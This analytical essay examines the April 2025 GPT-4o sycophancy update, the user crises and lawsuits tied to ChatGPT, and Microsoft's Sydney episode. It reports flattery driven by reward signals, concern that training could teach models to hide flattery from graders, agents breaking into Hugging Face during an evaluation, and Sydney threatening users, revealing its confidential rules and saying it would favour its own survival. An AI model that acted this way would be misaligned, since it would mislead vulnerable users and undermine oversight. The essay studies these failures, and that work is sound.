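Mowshowitz blamed OpenAI's training as well as its testing. He complained that OpenAI did not promise in its May post to stop using thumbs clicks as a reward and keep them only for assessment. That change would not have been enough in April, because the clicks also misled the A/B test, a danger he pointed out himself. OpenAI had said that an older signal was holding sycophancy in check. Mowshowitz concluded that adding a new reward signal can bring back a problem that an earlier one solved, so companies should test for old faults again whenever they change the training.

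Mowshowitz also found some good news in the mistakes. If carelessness caused much of the trouble, a company could improve a lot by taking more care, and it would have a commercial reason to do so because flattery makes a chatbot less useful. He did not think such measures would be enough for a superintelligent system.

### Flattery as a "dark pattern"

A dark pattern is a design that leads people to do something they would rather not do, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. The software engineer Sean Goedecke applied the term to ChatGPT in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, published the day before OpenAI's first explanation. He argued that constant praise keeps people talking to the chatbot, just as a video feed keeps them scrolling. He added that the habit could reinforce itself, since someone who publishes an essay that ChatGPT called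 groundbreaking, and finds that nobody reads it, may go back to ChatGPT for comfort.

Readers objected that a dark pattern has to be intentional. Goedecke answered that an unsubscribe button that breaks by accident traps customers just as well as one designed to fail. He also thought the flattery was largely deliberate, because companies want to keep users and to win public contests where people vote for the answer they prefer. As evidence he quoted former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, who recalled that people objected fiercely when an early memory feature showed them descriptions of themselves such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Developers had to hide the profiles, and Parakhin said this explained the "extreme sycophancy RLHF". He was probably recalling his time at Microsoft, so his story suggests a plausible motive for OpenAI but isn't direct evidence of one.

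Lambert was surprised by how many respected colleagues believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the reaction. He called the flattery a simple error in training and evaluation. The people who shape models' behaviour at the leading companies had told him that they were busy with other problems, and he wrote that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He also noted that longer conversations cost OpenAI money, though its huge user base is an advantage it has to protect.

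Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI gave weight to return rates, which complicates his account. Both could be right if the specialists who shaped the model's behaviour ignored return rates while others used them to choose which version to release.

*¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír* (2026), in the Mexican business magazine Expansión, quotes another sceptic, Enrique Cortés-Rello, director of a group called AI Hub. He said there was no evidence that developers had designed models specifically to keep people hooked. He argued that models learned to humour people from text written by humans, who like to please each other. This helps explain why most chatbots flatter a little, but not why ChatGPT became much worse in one week.

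Esben Kran, founder of the safety research firm Apart Research, was more worried about what companies would learn from the backlash. He told VentureBeat he feared the same behaviour would return "without the public noticing". Goedecke, who had a similar concern, thought experienced users had objected because the April update was bad at flattery, and that many ordinary users might have enjoyed it.

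Neither has shown that OpenAI or anyone else set out to hide flattery, but flattery can become hidden without anyone intending it. If a company withdraws versions whose flattery provokes complaints and keeps versions whose flattery people like, the flattery that remains will tend to be the kind people don't notice.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested how easily people miss sycophancy. They asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to be otherwise alike, including in how they replied to students who had made no mistake. With the agreeable chatbot, students relied more often on bad advice, corrected fewer misconceptions and did significantly worse. Yet they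 rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said in interviews that they had noticed no difference. The study is small and concerns agreement, not praise, but it supports Kran's fear that a model can mislead people without the gushing tone that made the April update easy to notice.

Kran and his colleagues built DarkBench, a benchmark that tests models for six manipulative habits, including sycophancy, false friendship and bias towards the developer's own products. Among the models they tested, which came from five companies, an earlier version of GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy. The April update may have changed the model sharply, or DarkBench may not have measured the sort of flattery that people noticed in April. Either way, customers could learn little about the new version from the earlier one's score.

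Kran thinks developers have to be "very opinionated" about what they want, for example by insisting on truth, because commercial incentives will otherwise produce flattery. OpenAI had already taken a position against flattery in its Model Spec, but GPT-4o still became sycophantic.

### Was it an alignment failure at all?

Few people seem to have argued at length that the April update had nothing to do with alignment, and doubts appear mostly in passing remarks. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that the update had caused a tenfold increase in the "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" arriving in his inbox. An OpenAI employee known as Roon replied, "Not clear to me this is bad." Mowshowitz answered that ten times as many theories might be welcome if their quality stayed the same, but he was confident it had not. According to Mowshowitz, the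 X user lumpenspace did say that something "has nothing to do with alignment", but was talking about another OpenAI model, o3, inventing its sources.

Willison described the episode as a personality bug, which makes it sound closer to a software fault than to an alignment problem. OpenAI's labels suggested the same view. It filed the May post under "Product" and never used the word "misalignment" in it, although it admitted to breaking the Model Spec. Lambert asked whether the new version might have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Nobody outside the company can check this, because OpenAI published no results for the update broken down by type of conversation.

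Whether the April update made GPT-4o less aligned depends on whose wishes matter. One X user joked that OpenAI had finally solved the alignment problem by giving people the "persistent glazing & validation" they crave. The update would be a success if alignment meant giving users whatever they reward at the moment. But the everyday definition also includes what developers intend and what users need, and by that definition the update was an alignment failure, even if most of the model's answers were good.

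*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a forum essay about more capable systems, explains why the label "alignment failure" can still mislead. It uses a chart by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that ranks how difficult alignment might turn out to be. The essay argues that if developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, the problem would sit at the easy end of the chart, and that failing there would be "particularly embarrassing". The essay's examples are other kinds of misbehaviour, but the April flattery fits the description, since users detected it without special tools.

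OpenAI's staff became more willing to describe the problem as one of alignment. In late 2025, Roon, an OpenAI employee, wrote that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon. He meant the version still available after the rollback, not just the withdrawn update. But after hearing from many severely depressed people who said the chatbot was keeping them from a darker place, he thought this was probably good unless it replaced something better in the long term.

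In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. GPT-4o's flattery was both unexpected and concerning by OpenAI's own account, so a similar failure today could plausibly qualify for such a report.

Academic papers usually cite the April update as a reason to study sycophancy, not as a case to investigate. Shapira and colleagues cite both of OpenAI's posts. Bo and colleagues wrote that the public incident showed an urgent need to measure the effects on users. They also attributed the weakening of the primary reward signal to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone, the same simplification several news reports made. Papers that rely on this version may make later readers too confident that researchers know the cause.

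### Hard problem or careless company

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and overruled its testers, which strongly suggests carelessness. After it began measuring and penalising sycophancy, it reported a sharp drop with GPT-5. If alignment were very difficult, an ordinary fix should not have worked so well.

Other companies' results make it harder to blame OpenAI alone. Anthropic was testing for sycophancy years before OpenAI, but its 2026 figures still showed Claude often flattering people when they discussed relationships or spirituality.

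Adler's objection that training against flattery may teach a model to flatter only when nobody will notice also applies to the improvement in GPT-5. Cotra had described the same possibility in 2021, and the chatbot in the booking experiment did something similar when it replaced its lies with subtler persuasion. A lower score from an automatic grader can't rule out that GPT-5 hides its flattery, though none of this shows that it does. A better test would measure effects on people, as the Stanford study did when it tested whether users were less willing to apologise after talking to a chatbot.

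Adler, writing as sjadler a week after the rollback, said the missing tests were only part of the problem. He feared that preventing misbehaviour might be far harder than "today's world can manage". The April update alone cannot justify that fear, because OpenAI had not yet tried the obvious precautions, so the failure shows little about how well those precautions work.

John Pressman, who writes about language models, said outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic were "taking all reasonable steps", which he considered the bad news, or were simply incompetent. He thought OpenAI's account lacked the detail needed to distinguish a botched release from a much deeper problem, and that this ignorance was, for the time being, a bigger problem than the behaviour itself. Mowshowitz replied that the account was detailed enough to condemn the release decision but conceded that it explained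 much less about training. His distinction holds up, because the evidence of carelessness concerns testing and release, while the information that would show how hard the flattery was to prevent, such as the weights of the reward signals, is missing.

Later failures suggest that poor training incentives are a wider problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes the misbehaviour of newer models mainly to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, and says that training a model's character has not overcome this in practice. Personal advice is also hard to check, so users' ratings of it are grades of this kind.

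*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post from July 2026, lists GPT-4o's sycophancy as the first of three warning signs at OpenAI, followed by o3's strange, barely readable reasoning and a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. The post blames OpenAI for optimizing behaviour without caring what values its models acquire. A commenter agreed that the sycophancy and the break-in were extremely serious but argued that the evidence about o3 was too weak to include it. The author later told readers to discount most of the post, after a prediction that Claude was better in this respect had failed. This weakens the case that the failures are peculiar to OpenAI.

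Cotra's essay describes a disagreement between optimists and pessimists that would remain even if OpenAI published everything. Optimists expect developers to practise on milder versions of the problem and then adapt the solutions to more powerful systems. Pessimists expect little practice with the hardest part, deliberate deception. The April update gave OpenAI practice with a fault that users reported for free over a weekend, but no practice in finding one that users enjoy or cannot see.

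## How later reporting linked the episode to delusion and death

In early May 2025, days after the rollback, Rolling Stone published Miles Klee's accounts of people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots. Klee had spoken to relatives of people who believed what a chatbot told them, whereas most of the April screenshots had come from users who were joking or testing the model.

Klee retold one case in KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, a podcast episode from that September. A woman he calls Kat said her husband began using a chatbot around 2023, at first to compose messages to her. Soon he was asking it philosophical questions, and within weeks he believed he was a chosen one who could save the universe. Klee prefers the term "AI delusion" to "psychosis", partly because some of the people he writes about have no diagnosis of a psychotic illness.

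Kat's account rests on her memory, and her story predates GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the April 2025 update can't explain it. But Rolling Stone published its report while the flattery was still in the news. Slashdot's headline mentioned a Reddit thread about "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" and then the rollback, as if one had led to the other.

### From flattery to delusion

Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported the best-known case in June, in a story that also ran in The Star as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him that the world "was built to contain you" and that he was waking up. He lost touch with reality, and he said the chatbot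 almost killed him.

Hill also interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. He told her that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user", and Longreads (2025) included the remark in its excerpt. Yudkowsky was talking about a company's incentives, but a reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusion because it was good for business.

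Four former government technologists wrote the brief that Georgetown Law published on 30 July in response to Hill's story. They explained the April update and the reward signal built from users' clicks, then listed Hill's cases among the harms of sycophancy. They did not claim that the update had caused those cases, but they did not mention that Torres's crisis began after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

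They also suggested that cuts to safety work helped to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI had dissolved its team for controlling superintelligent systems in May 2024, and in April 2025 it had reportedly reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts don't explain the flattery, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to cut short, though they are consistent with a company in a hurry. The brief is more useful for its list of open questions. One was how OpenAI had told users that they had received replies it considered a possible safety concern. This matters because a user in the middle of a delusion was unlikely to read a post on the company's website.

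Axios' *AI sycophancy*, from the same summer, linked the rollback to mental health but also explained the role of training. Caleb Sponheim of the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group told the site that models learn to give answers people rate highly, and that developers decide what the rewards are. The article names nobody who came to harm.

The Wall Street Journal added better evidence. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* describes how Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, an autistic man who came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a major scientific breakthrough, and who was hospitalized with psychosis. Her colleague Sam Schechner and the data reporter Sam Kessler then collected publicly searchable ChatGPT conversations. Readers can tell from these logs whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, which a relative may not know,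 but not how common such conversations are.

In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. Adam had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died by suicide on 11 April, about two weeks before the April update.

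After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. This fault is different from flattery, because a model may respond safely to a dangerous message early in a conversation and fail to do so after hundreds of exchanges, even if its developers never trained it on thumbs-up clicks.

### Nearly 50 cases and 0.07% of users

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine.

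Those cases show that the problem reached well beyond one or two unusual people, but not how common it was. Reporters hear from people who recognise what happened and are willing to talk, so the true number could be far higher. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, and some of them would have had a crisis that year whatever software they used. The word "during" is accurate, but it does not mean that ChatGPT caused the crises, as many readers will assume.

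After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that a further 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

These percentages do have a denominator, but they measure signs of illness, not its causes. Someone whose mania has nothing to do with ChatGPT may still show signs of it while asking for a recipe. The estimate is also very sensitive to errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would make up 400,000 of the 560,000. Missed cases are just as possible, since many people hide their symptoms or never mention them. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone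 to delusional thinking. That range measures how many people might be vulnerable, not how many were in crisis.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, puts the number of people affected at about three million a week, but the two groups in the Times add up to less than 1.8 million. The larger figure probably includes people whose messages showed signs of suicidal planning, whom OpenAI estimated separately.

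Neither the Times nor OpenAI can tell from these figures whether the April update made anything worse. OpenAI took its sample months later, when ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5. It has not published a comparison that applies the same method to conversations from before, during and after the update. Such a comparison would be useful because the update was close to an experiment: OpenAI changed the model for nearly everyone within two days and changed it back within a week.

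In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have used the chatbot for longer. The same uncertainty applies to the Times's cases, many of which involve people who spent hours a day with ChatGPT.

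### The lawsuits and the end of GPT-4o

By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a guide on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three other plaintiffs, including Jacob Irwin, sued over harm they said they had suffered.

On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted a request to coordinate these eight cases and four newer ones before a single judge because they raise common questions (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. OpenAI supported the request, and Adam Raine's father opposed it.

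The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the original eight cases concerned the "same AI product (and even version)". They said it fostered dependency through a memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", pressure to keep talking and constant availability. By "version" they appear to mean GPT-4o as a whole. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups bringing the cases, describes them as arising from OpenAI's "GPT-4o product". *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the law firm McGuireWoods' summary of the suit over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, likewise reports that his parents blame ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

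OpenAI has contested causation. In the Raine case it denied the allegations and argued that, if anything could be called a cause, Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. That defence is awkward for a company that knew teenagers used its product and knew its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Still, each family will have to prove that the chatbot caused harm, beyond showing that it behaved badly.

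Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, had died the day before. In October her parents sued, alleging that GPT-4o had advised her to stop taking her medication and to hide this from her doctors. The alleged advice closely resembles the April 2025 screenshot in which ChatGPT congratulated a user for stopping their "meds", but the lawsuit involves an identified patient. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

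Later allegations also cover ChatGPT use after GPT-4o was retired. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, began discussing Stoic philosophy with ChatGPT in January 2026 and died by suicide on 22 April, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His parents allege that over three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. GPT-4o was unavailable in ChatGPT for more than two of those months. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports two other October suits, whose plaintiffs allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis.

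Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts under consumer protection laws. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa accused the company of letting ChatGPT encourage paranoia and coach people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. The lawsuits concern the few people who talk to it for hours, and the average reveals little about them.

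Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states had not proven their allegations in court when they sued.

### Which model people were talking to

The April update was live for about four days, and none of the well-documented crises began during them.

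| Case | When the conversations took place | Model probably involved |
|---|---|---|
| Kat's husband | From around 2023 | Older than GPT-4o |
| A woman's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission about her son's delusional breakdown | Before the complaint in March 2025 | GPT-4o from before the April update |
| Adam Raine | March and April 2025 | Earlier GPT-4o, then the March version |
| Eugene Torres | From May 2025 | The restored March version or a later one |
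| Bowen Wan | Up to February 2026 | GPT-4o, nine months after the rollback |
| Mathias Habib | January to April 2026 | Mostly models that outlasted GPT-4o |

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mentions the complaint to the regulator. The complaint fits with what OpenAI executives told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In March, Altman and others received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it was "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". OpenAI therefore had a sign of trouble about a month before the update that drew wide attention to ChatGPT's flattery.

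Hill and Valentino-DeVries distinguish carefully between versions of GPT-4o, pointing out that the restored version was also sycophantic and that ChatGPT acted as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer. But they tell Adam Raine's story immediately after that of the April update, so a hasty reader could conclude that the update caused his death. The Decoder's summary also mentions the March version. The lawsuits avoid the question of versions by treating GPT-4o as a single product.

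Widening the accusation from four days to nearly two years is reasonable in law, because a family has to show that the product their relative used was defective, and the withdrawn update is only a small part of that product's history. It also covers events outside those four days. But OpenAI's account of the extra reward signal and the weakened primary signal applies only to the April update, and the company has never described how it trained the March version. A writer who uses the May post to explain what happened to Torres is therefore applying an explanation of one model to a different one.

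There is stronger evidence that GPT-4o as a whole was more dangerous than it needed to be. In October 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues also found that the newer model did better. In that audit, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek outside help peaked at the fourth of 20 turns, which is consistent with OpenAI's admission about long conversations. If a newer model can handle the same messages better, GPT-4o's behaviour was not inherent to chatbots.

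These tests used invented users, so they show what GPT-4o tended to write but not how it affected anyone. The cases of Kat's husband and Mathias Habib also suggest that some of the danger comes from long, intimate conversations with any persuasive chatbot. The April update could still matter to the lawsuits even if it harmed no one, because on 2 May 2025 OpenAI publicly acknowledged that this kind of behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. After that, it could not plausibly claim that nobody had thought of the risk.

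Some OpenAI staff had considered the risk of such harm much earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

### The dial

Hill and Valentino-DeVries open their investigation by describing a company that "turns a dial" on its chatbot and "inadvertently destabilises" some of the people who talk to it. The dial is an apt metaphor because developers do set numerical weights on their reward signals, and raising one can change how a model treats everybody at once. The word "inadvertently" distinguishes what OpenAI chose from what it intended.

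But OpenAI had no single dial for flattery. By the company's own account, several changes combined to produce it. In the worked example earlier, flattery rose unevenly. The first two changes together raised the share of flattering replies by less than four percentage points, and the third added 11. OpenAI would also have lost other improvements by going back further than the March version.

The article uses the dial to mean different things. At first it seems to be the training that made ChatGPT more agreeable. Later, OpenAI has turned a dial that "made usage go up", which also covers the company's decision to release the version that users came back to most. By the end, users control the dial themselves by choosing a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". These are different adjustments, though a reader might conclude that they all change the same thing. Choosing a friendly tone from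 a menu does not change what the model learned from years of human ratings, and a user who picks "candid" has no guarantee that the model will contradict a delusion.

The article also describes OpenAI as looking for the "optimal setting" that attracts users without harming them. There may be no such setting, because praise that pleases one person may convince another that he is a prophet.

### What the harm stories blamed

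In a very long article, the Times spent one sentence explaining that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It spent much more space on return rates, competition and the company's valuation. The Decoder's summary omits the sentence on training and states that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates. That claim goes further than the Times's evidence, because employees told the newspaper that OpenAI used return rates to compare finished versions, but none said it had trained the model on them.

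The lawyers had a practical reason to talk about design. American law protects websites from many claims over what other people post on them, so people who sue social media companies have learned to blame the product's features. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a June 2026 ruling in which a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was evidence that the platform's design had harmed a child, regardless of its content. The article predicts that people suing AI companies will make the same argument. "Defective design" is a sound legal category, but it describes the finished product, and a jury can accept it without learning how training produced the defect.

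The states went further, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, summarise the accusation as marketing a product as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable people to serious risks. This may prove true of some decisions, but OpenAI's written rules opposed flattery, so the April update conflicted with the company's own standards as well as its customers' interests. OpenAI rewarded approval, which led to flattery, and then released the model despite its testers' doubts. That history is consistent with carelessness and does not require anyone to have planned the flattery.

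IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that lawyers for Wan's parents compare two parts of OpenAI's Model Spec. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one for medical advice. This would put the fault partly in the company's stated intentions, as well as in the model's failure to follow them.

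Coverage continued to present the chatbot as an uncanny machine. Hill's June story quoted ChatGPT telling Torres that he was waking from a false world, and Klee told KQED's listeners that a chatbot will discuss any mystical idea because "it wants you to keep using it". Neither had to believe that the machine had a plan, but readers could easily get that impression. The state lawsuits combine the same two kinds of story. They describe chatbots that flatter the vulnerable and "cyberhacking agents" that broke into other companies, and Idaho's lawyers warned of "civilizational collapse".

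In September 2026, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The court had not ruled when Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată* reported on the request that autumn. The eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, but nobody in that coverage uses the word "aligned" about the chatbot that congratulated people for giving up their medication.

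## Whether the episode explained alignment better than Sydney did

Another chatbot had prompted talk of misaligned AI two years before the April update. In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Some testers soon posted threats they had received from the chatbot. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, collected examples in a forum post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*.

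### What Sydney wrote

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing's chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. His column also ran in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). He introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that such a self would be tired of its rules and would want to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour it wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. When Roose said he was happily married, it told him that he and his wife had just had "a boring Valentine's Day dinner together." When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice with links, then returned to talking about love.

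Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot and that most people would use it for homework and shopping. He also wrote that Sydney was not sentient and could describe destructive acts but not carry them out. But his column describes a "split personality" and a foreboding feeling that AI had "crossed a threshold", and those phrases are easier to remember than his caveats.

Other testers received threats. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old German student, got the chatbot to reveal its code name and what looked like its confidential rules. Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* quotes a later reply to von Hagen about choosing between his survival and its own: "I would probably choose my own." In an exchange from Hubinger's collection, a person asked where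 the second Avatar film was showing nearby, and the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told them, "You have not been a good user".

Most of this evidence is screenshots, as it is for the April update. Hubinger could not be certain that every example was real, but thought their shared repetitive style would be hard for a person to fake. Microsoft soon confirmed that long chats could go wrong.

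### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft gave its explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It had found that chats of 15 or more questions could produce replies that were repetitive or not in the tone it had designed. It suggested this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft expected that most people would never run into this.

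In the same post, the company reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. That figure may have been a fair measure of the search results, but a few frightening conversations barely change an average. OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness two years later.

Microsoft then announced, in a second post under the same title, that it would limit chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. It soon began to relax the limits. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports an increase to 15 turns per session, the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. Microsoft was updating the chatbot daily, so it may have had good reason to think that 15 turns had become safe. But a limit on length only ends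 the conversation before the fault is likely to appear, without changing the model.

More recent research makes Microsoft's account more believable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models can drift away from their default assistant character, often when an emotionally vulnerable person confides in them. In one conversation, the open model Qwen 3 32B told a traumatised user that it would always be there, supported the user's plan to go "off-grid", and missed a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers capped some of the model's internal activity, it still offered comfort but pointed the user towards other people. The research was done three years later on different models, so it cannot show what happened inside Bing. It does suggest that Sydney has something in common with the later cases of psychological harm, many of which also involved very long conversations.

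Conversation length cannot fully explain Sydney's replies, since most long conversations do not end with a chatbot declaring love or making threats. Something the model had learned must have made those replies likely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared love.

Microsoft said much less about Sydney's training than OpenAI said about GPT-4o's after the April 2025 update. Microsoft's responsible AI document *The new Bing* (April 2023) names GPT-4 as one of the technologies behind the chatbot. It explains that the system gave the model search results and a "metaprompt" (Microsoft's term for a system prompt), and used classifiers to flag harmful text. Microsoft called the trouble in long chats "conversational drift". Microsoft does not appear to have published an account of the reward signals or training examples that shaped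 Sydney's manner.

In a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues, without RLHF. He based this partly on a talk by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering. He interpreted the talk as describing only training on examples. He also quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing to use its technology without training it more. Gwern later wrote that his theory had been confirmed. Microsoft's April document supports the claim that Sydney was a GPT-4 model, but the Journal report is only indirect evidence that Microsoft skipped RLHF.

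There may have been another warning. Mikhail Parakhin, then a senior Microsoft executive, wrote that Sydney had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". But Fortune (2023) describes an earlier version telling a user in India named Gupta, "You are alone and powerless", months before Roose's conversation. Scott had told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but Microsoft could have discovered this one from public use.

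### How commentators read Sydney at the time

Hubinger was surprised by how bad Bing's fine-tuning (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant) appeared to be, since many of the failures seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. He suggested a "scary hypothesis" that Bing might use a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures in which a model seems to act on aims of its own might be harder to train out of larger models. Some evidence from a paper he had worked on supported this possibility.

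If Gwern was right, though, people could learn little about that hypothesis from Sydney. As one forum reader pointed out, a model without RLHF can't be evidence that RLHF fails at scale. The April update had gone through a lot of RLHF, which made it worse. So Sydney is probably an example of a developer doing too little to shape a model's behaviour, and GPT-4o of a developer rewarding the wrong thing.

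Sceptics explained Sydney as text prediction. Roose himself suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions had made an unhinged reply more likely. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the conversation to improvised theatre, where a performer goes along with whatever a partner proposes. On this view, the chatbot played a machine with dark secrets because Roose had set up that scene.

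The sceptics' reading is probably the best description of what happened to Roose, and they were right that explaining it doesn't require a jealous mind. That doesn't rule out an alignment failure, because Microsoft wanted a search assistant and released one that would play a jealous lover to a user who had asked it to stop. Their reading is harder to apply to the Avatar exchange, in which the user had asked only about cinema times.

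Holden Karnofsky, whose blog Cold Takes had published Cotra's essay on sycophants, accepted most of the sceptical reading but was still worried. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he guessed that the chatbot was acting out a story it had seen and had not developed goals of its own. He thought the fault might be easy to fix and that Bing posed no risk of catastrophe. He was disturbed that nobody could clearly explain the behaviour while companies raced to build bigger models. He expected Microsoft to make Bing less strange and feared that this "might even provide false reassurance."

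The press mostly described Sydney as a machine turning on its users. TIME called its threats "a sign of worse to come". *Bing Unbound*, a round-up from DeepLearning.AI, compared the chatbot to "a classic Hollywood rogue AI", though it concluded more soberly that text generators were still alarmingly unpredictable. The American Spectator's *Bing’s New AI Assistant Went Rogue* welcomed the bad behaviour for drawing attention to alignment, a "previously overlooked issue".

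### What an accurate lesson would contain

The two episodes can be compared by asking what a reader would need to learn from either of them. Six points cover most of it:

- The fault comes from training, so nobody wrote it into the program.
- What a developer wants and what it rewards are different things, and a model learns what it is rewarded for.
- A model can do well on its tests and still be faulty.
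- Nobody has to intend the fault.
- The model needs no feelings or malice.
- A more capable model could make the same kind of fault harder to see.

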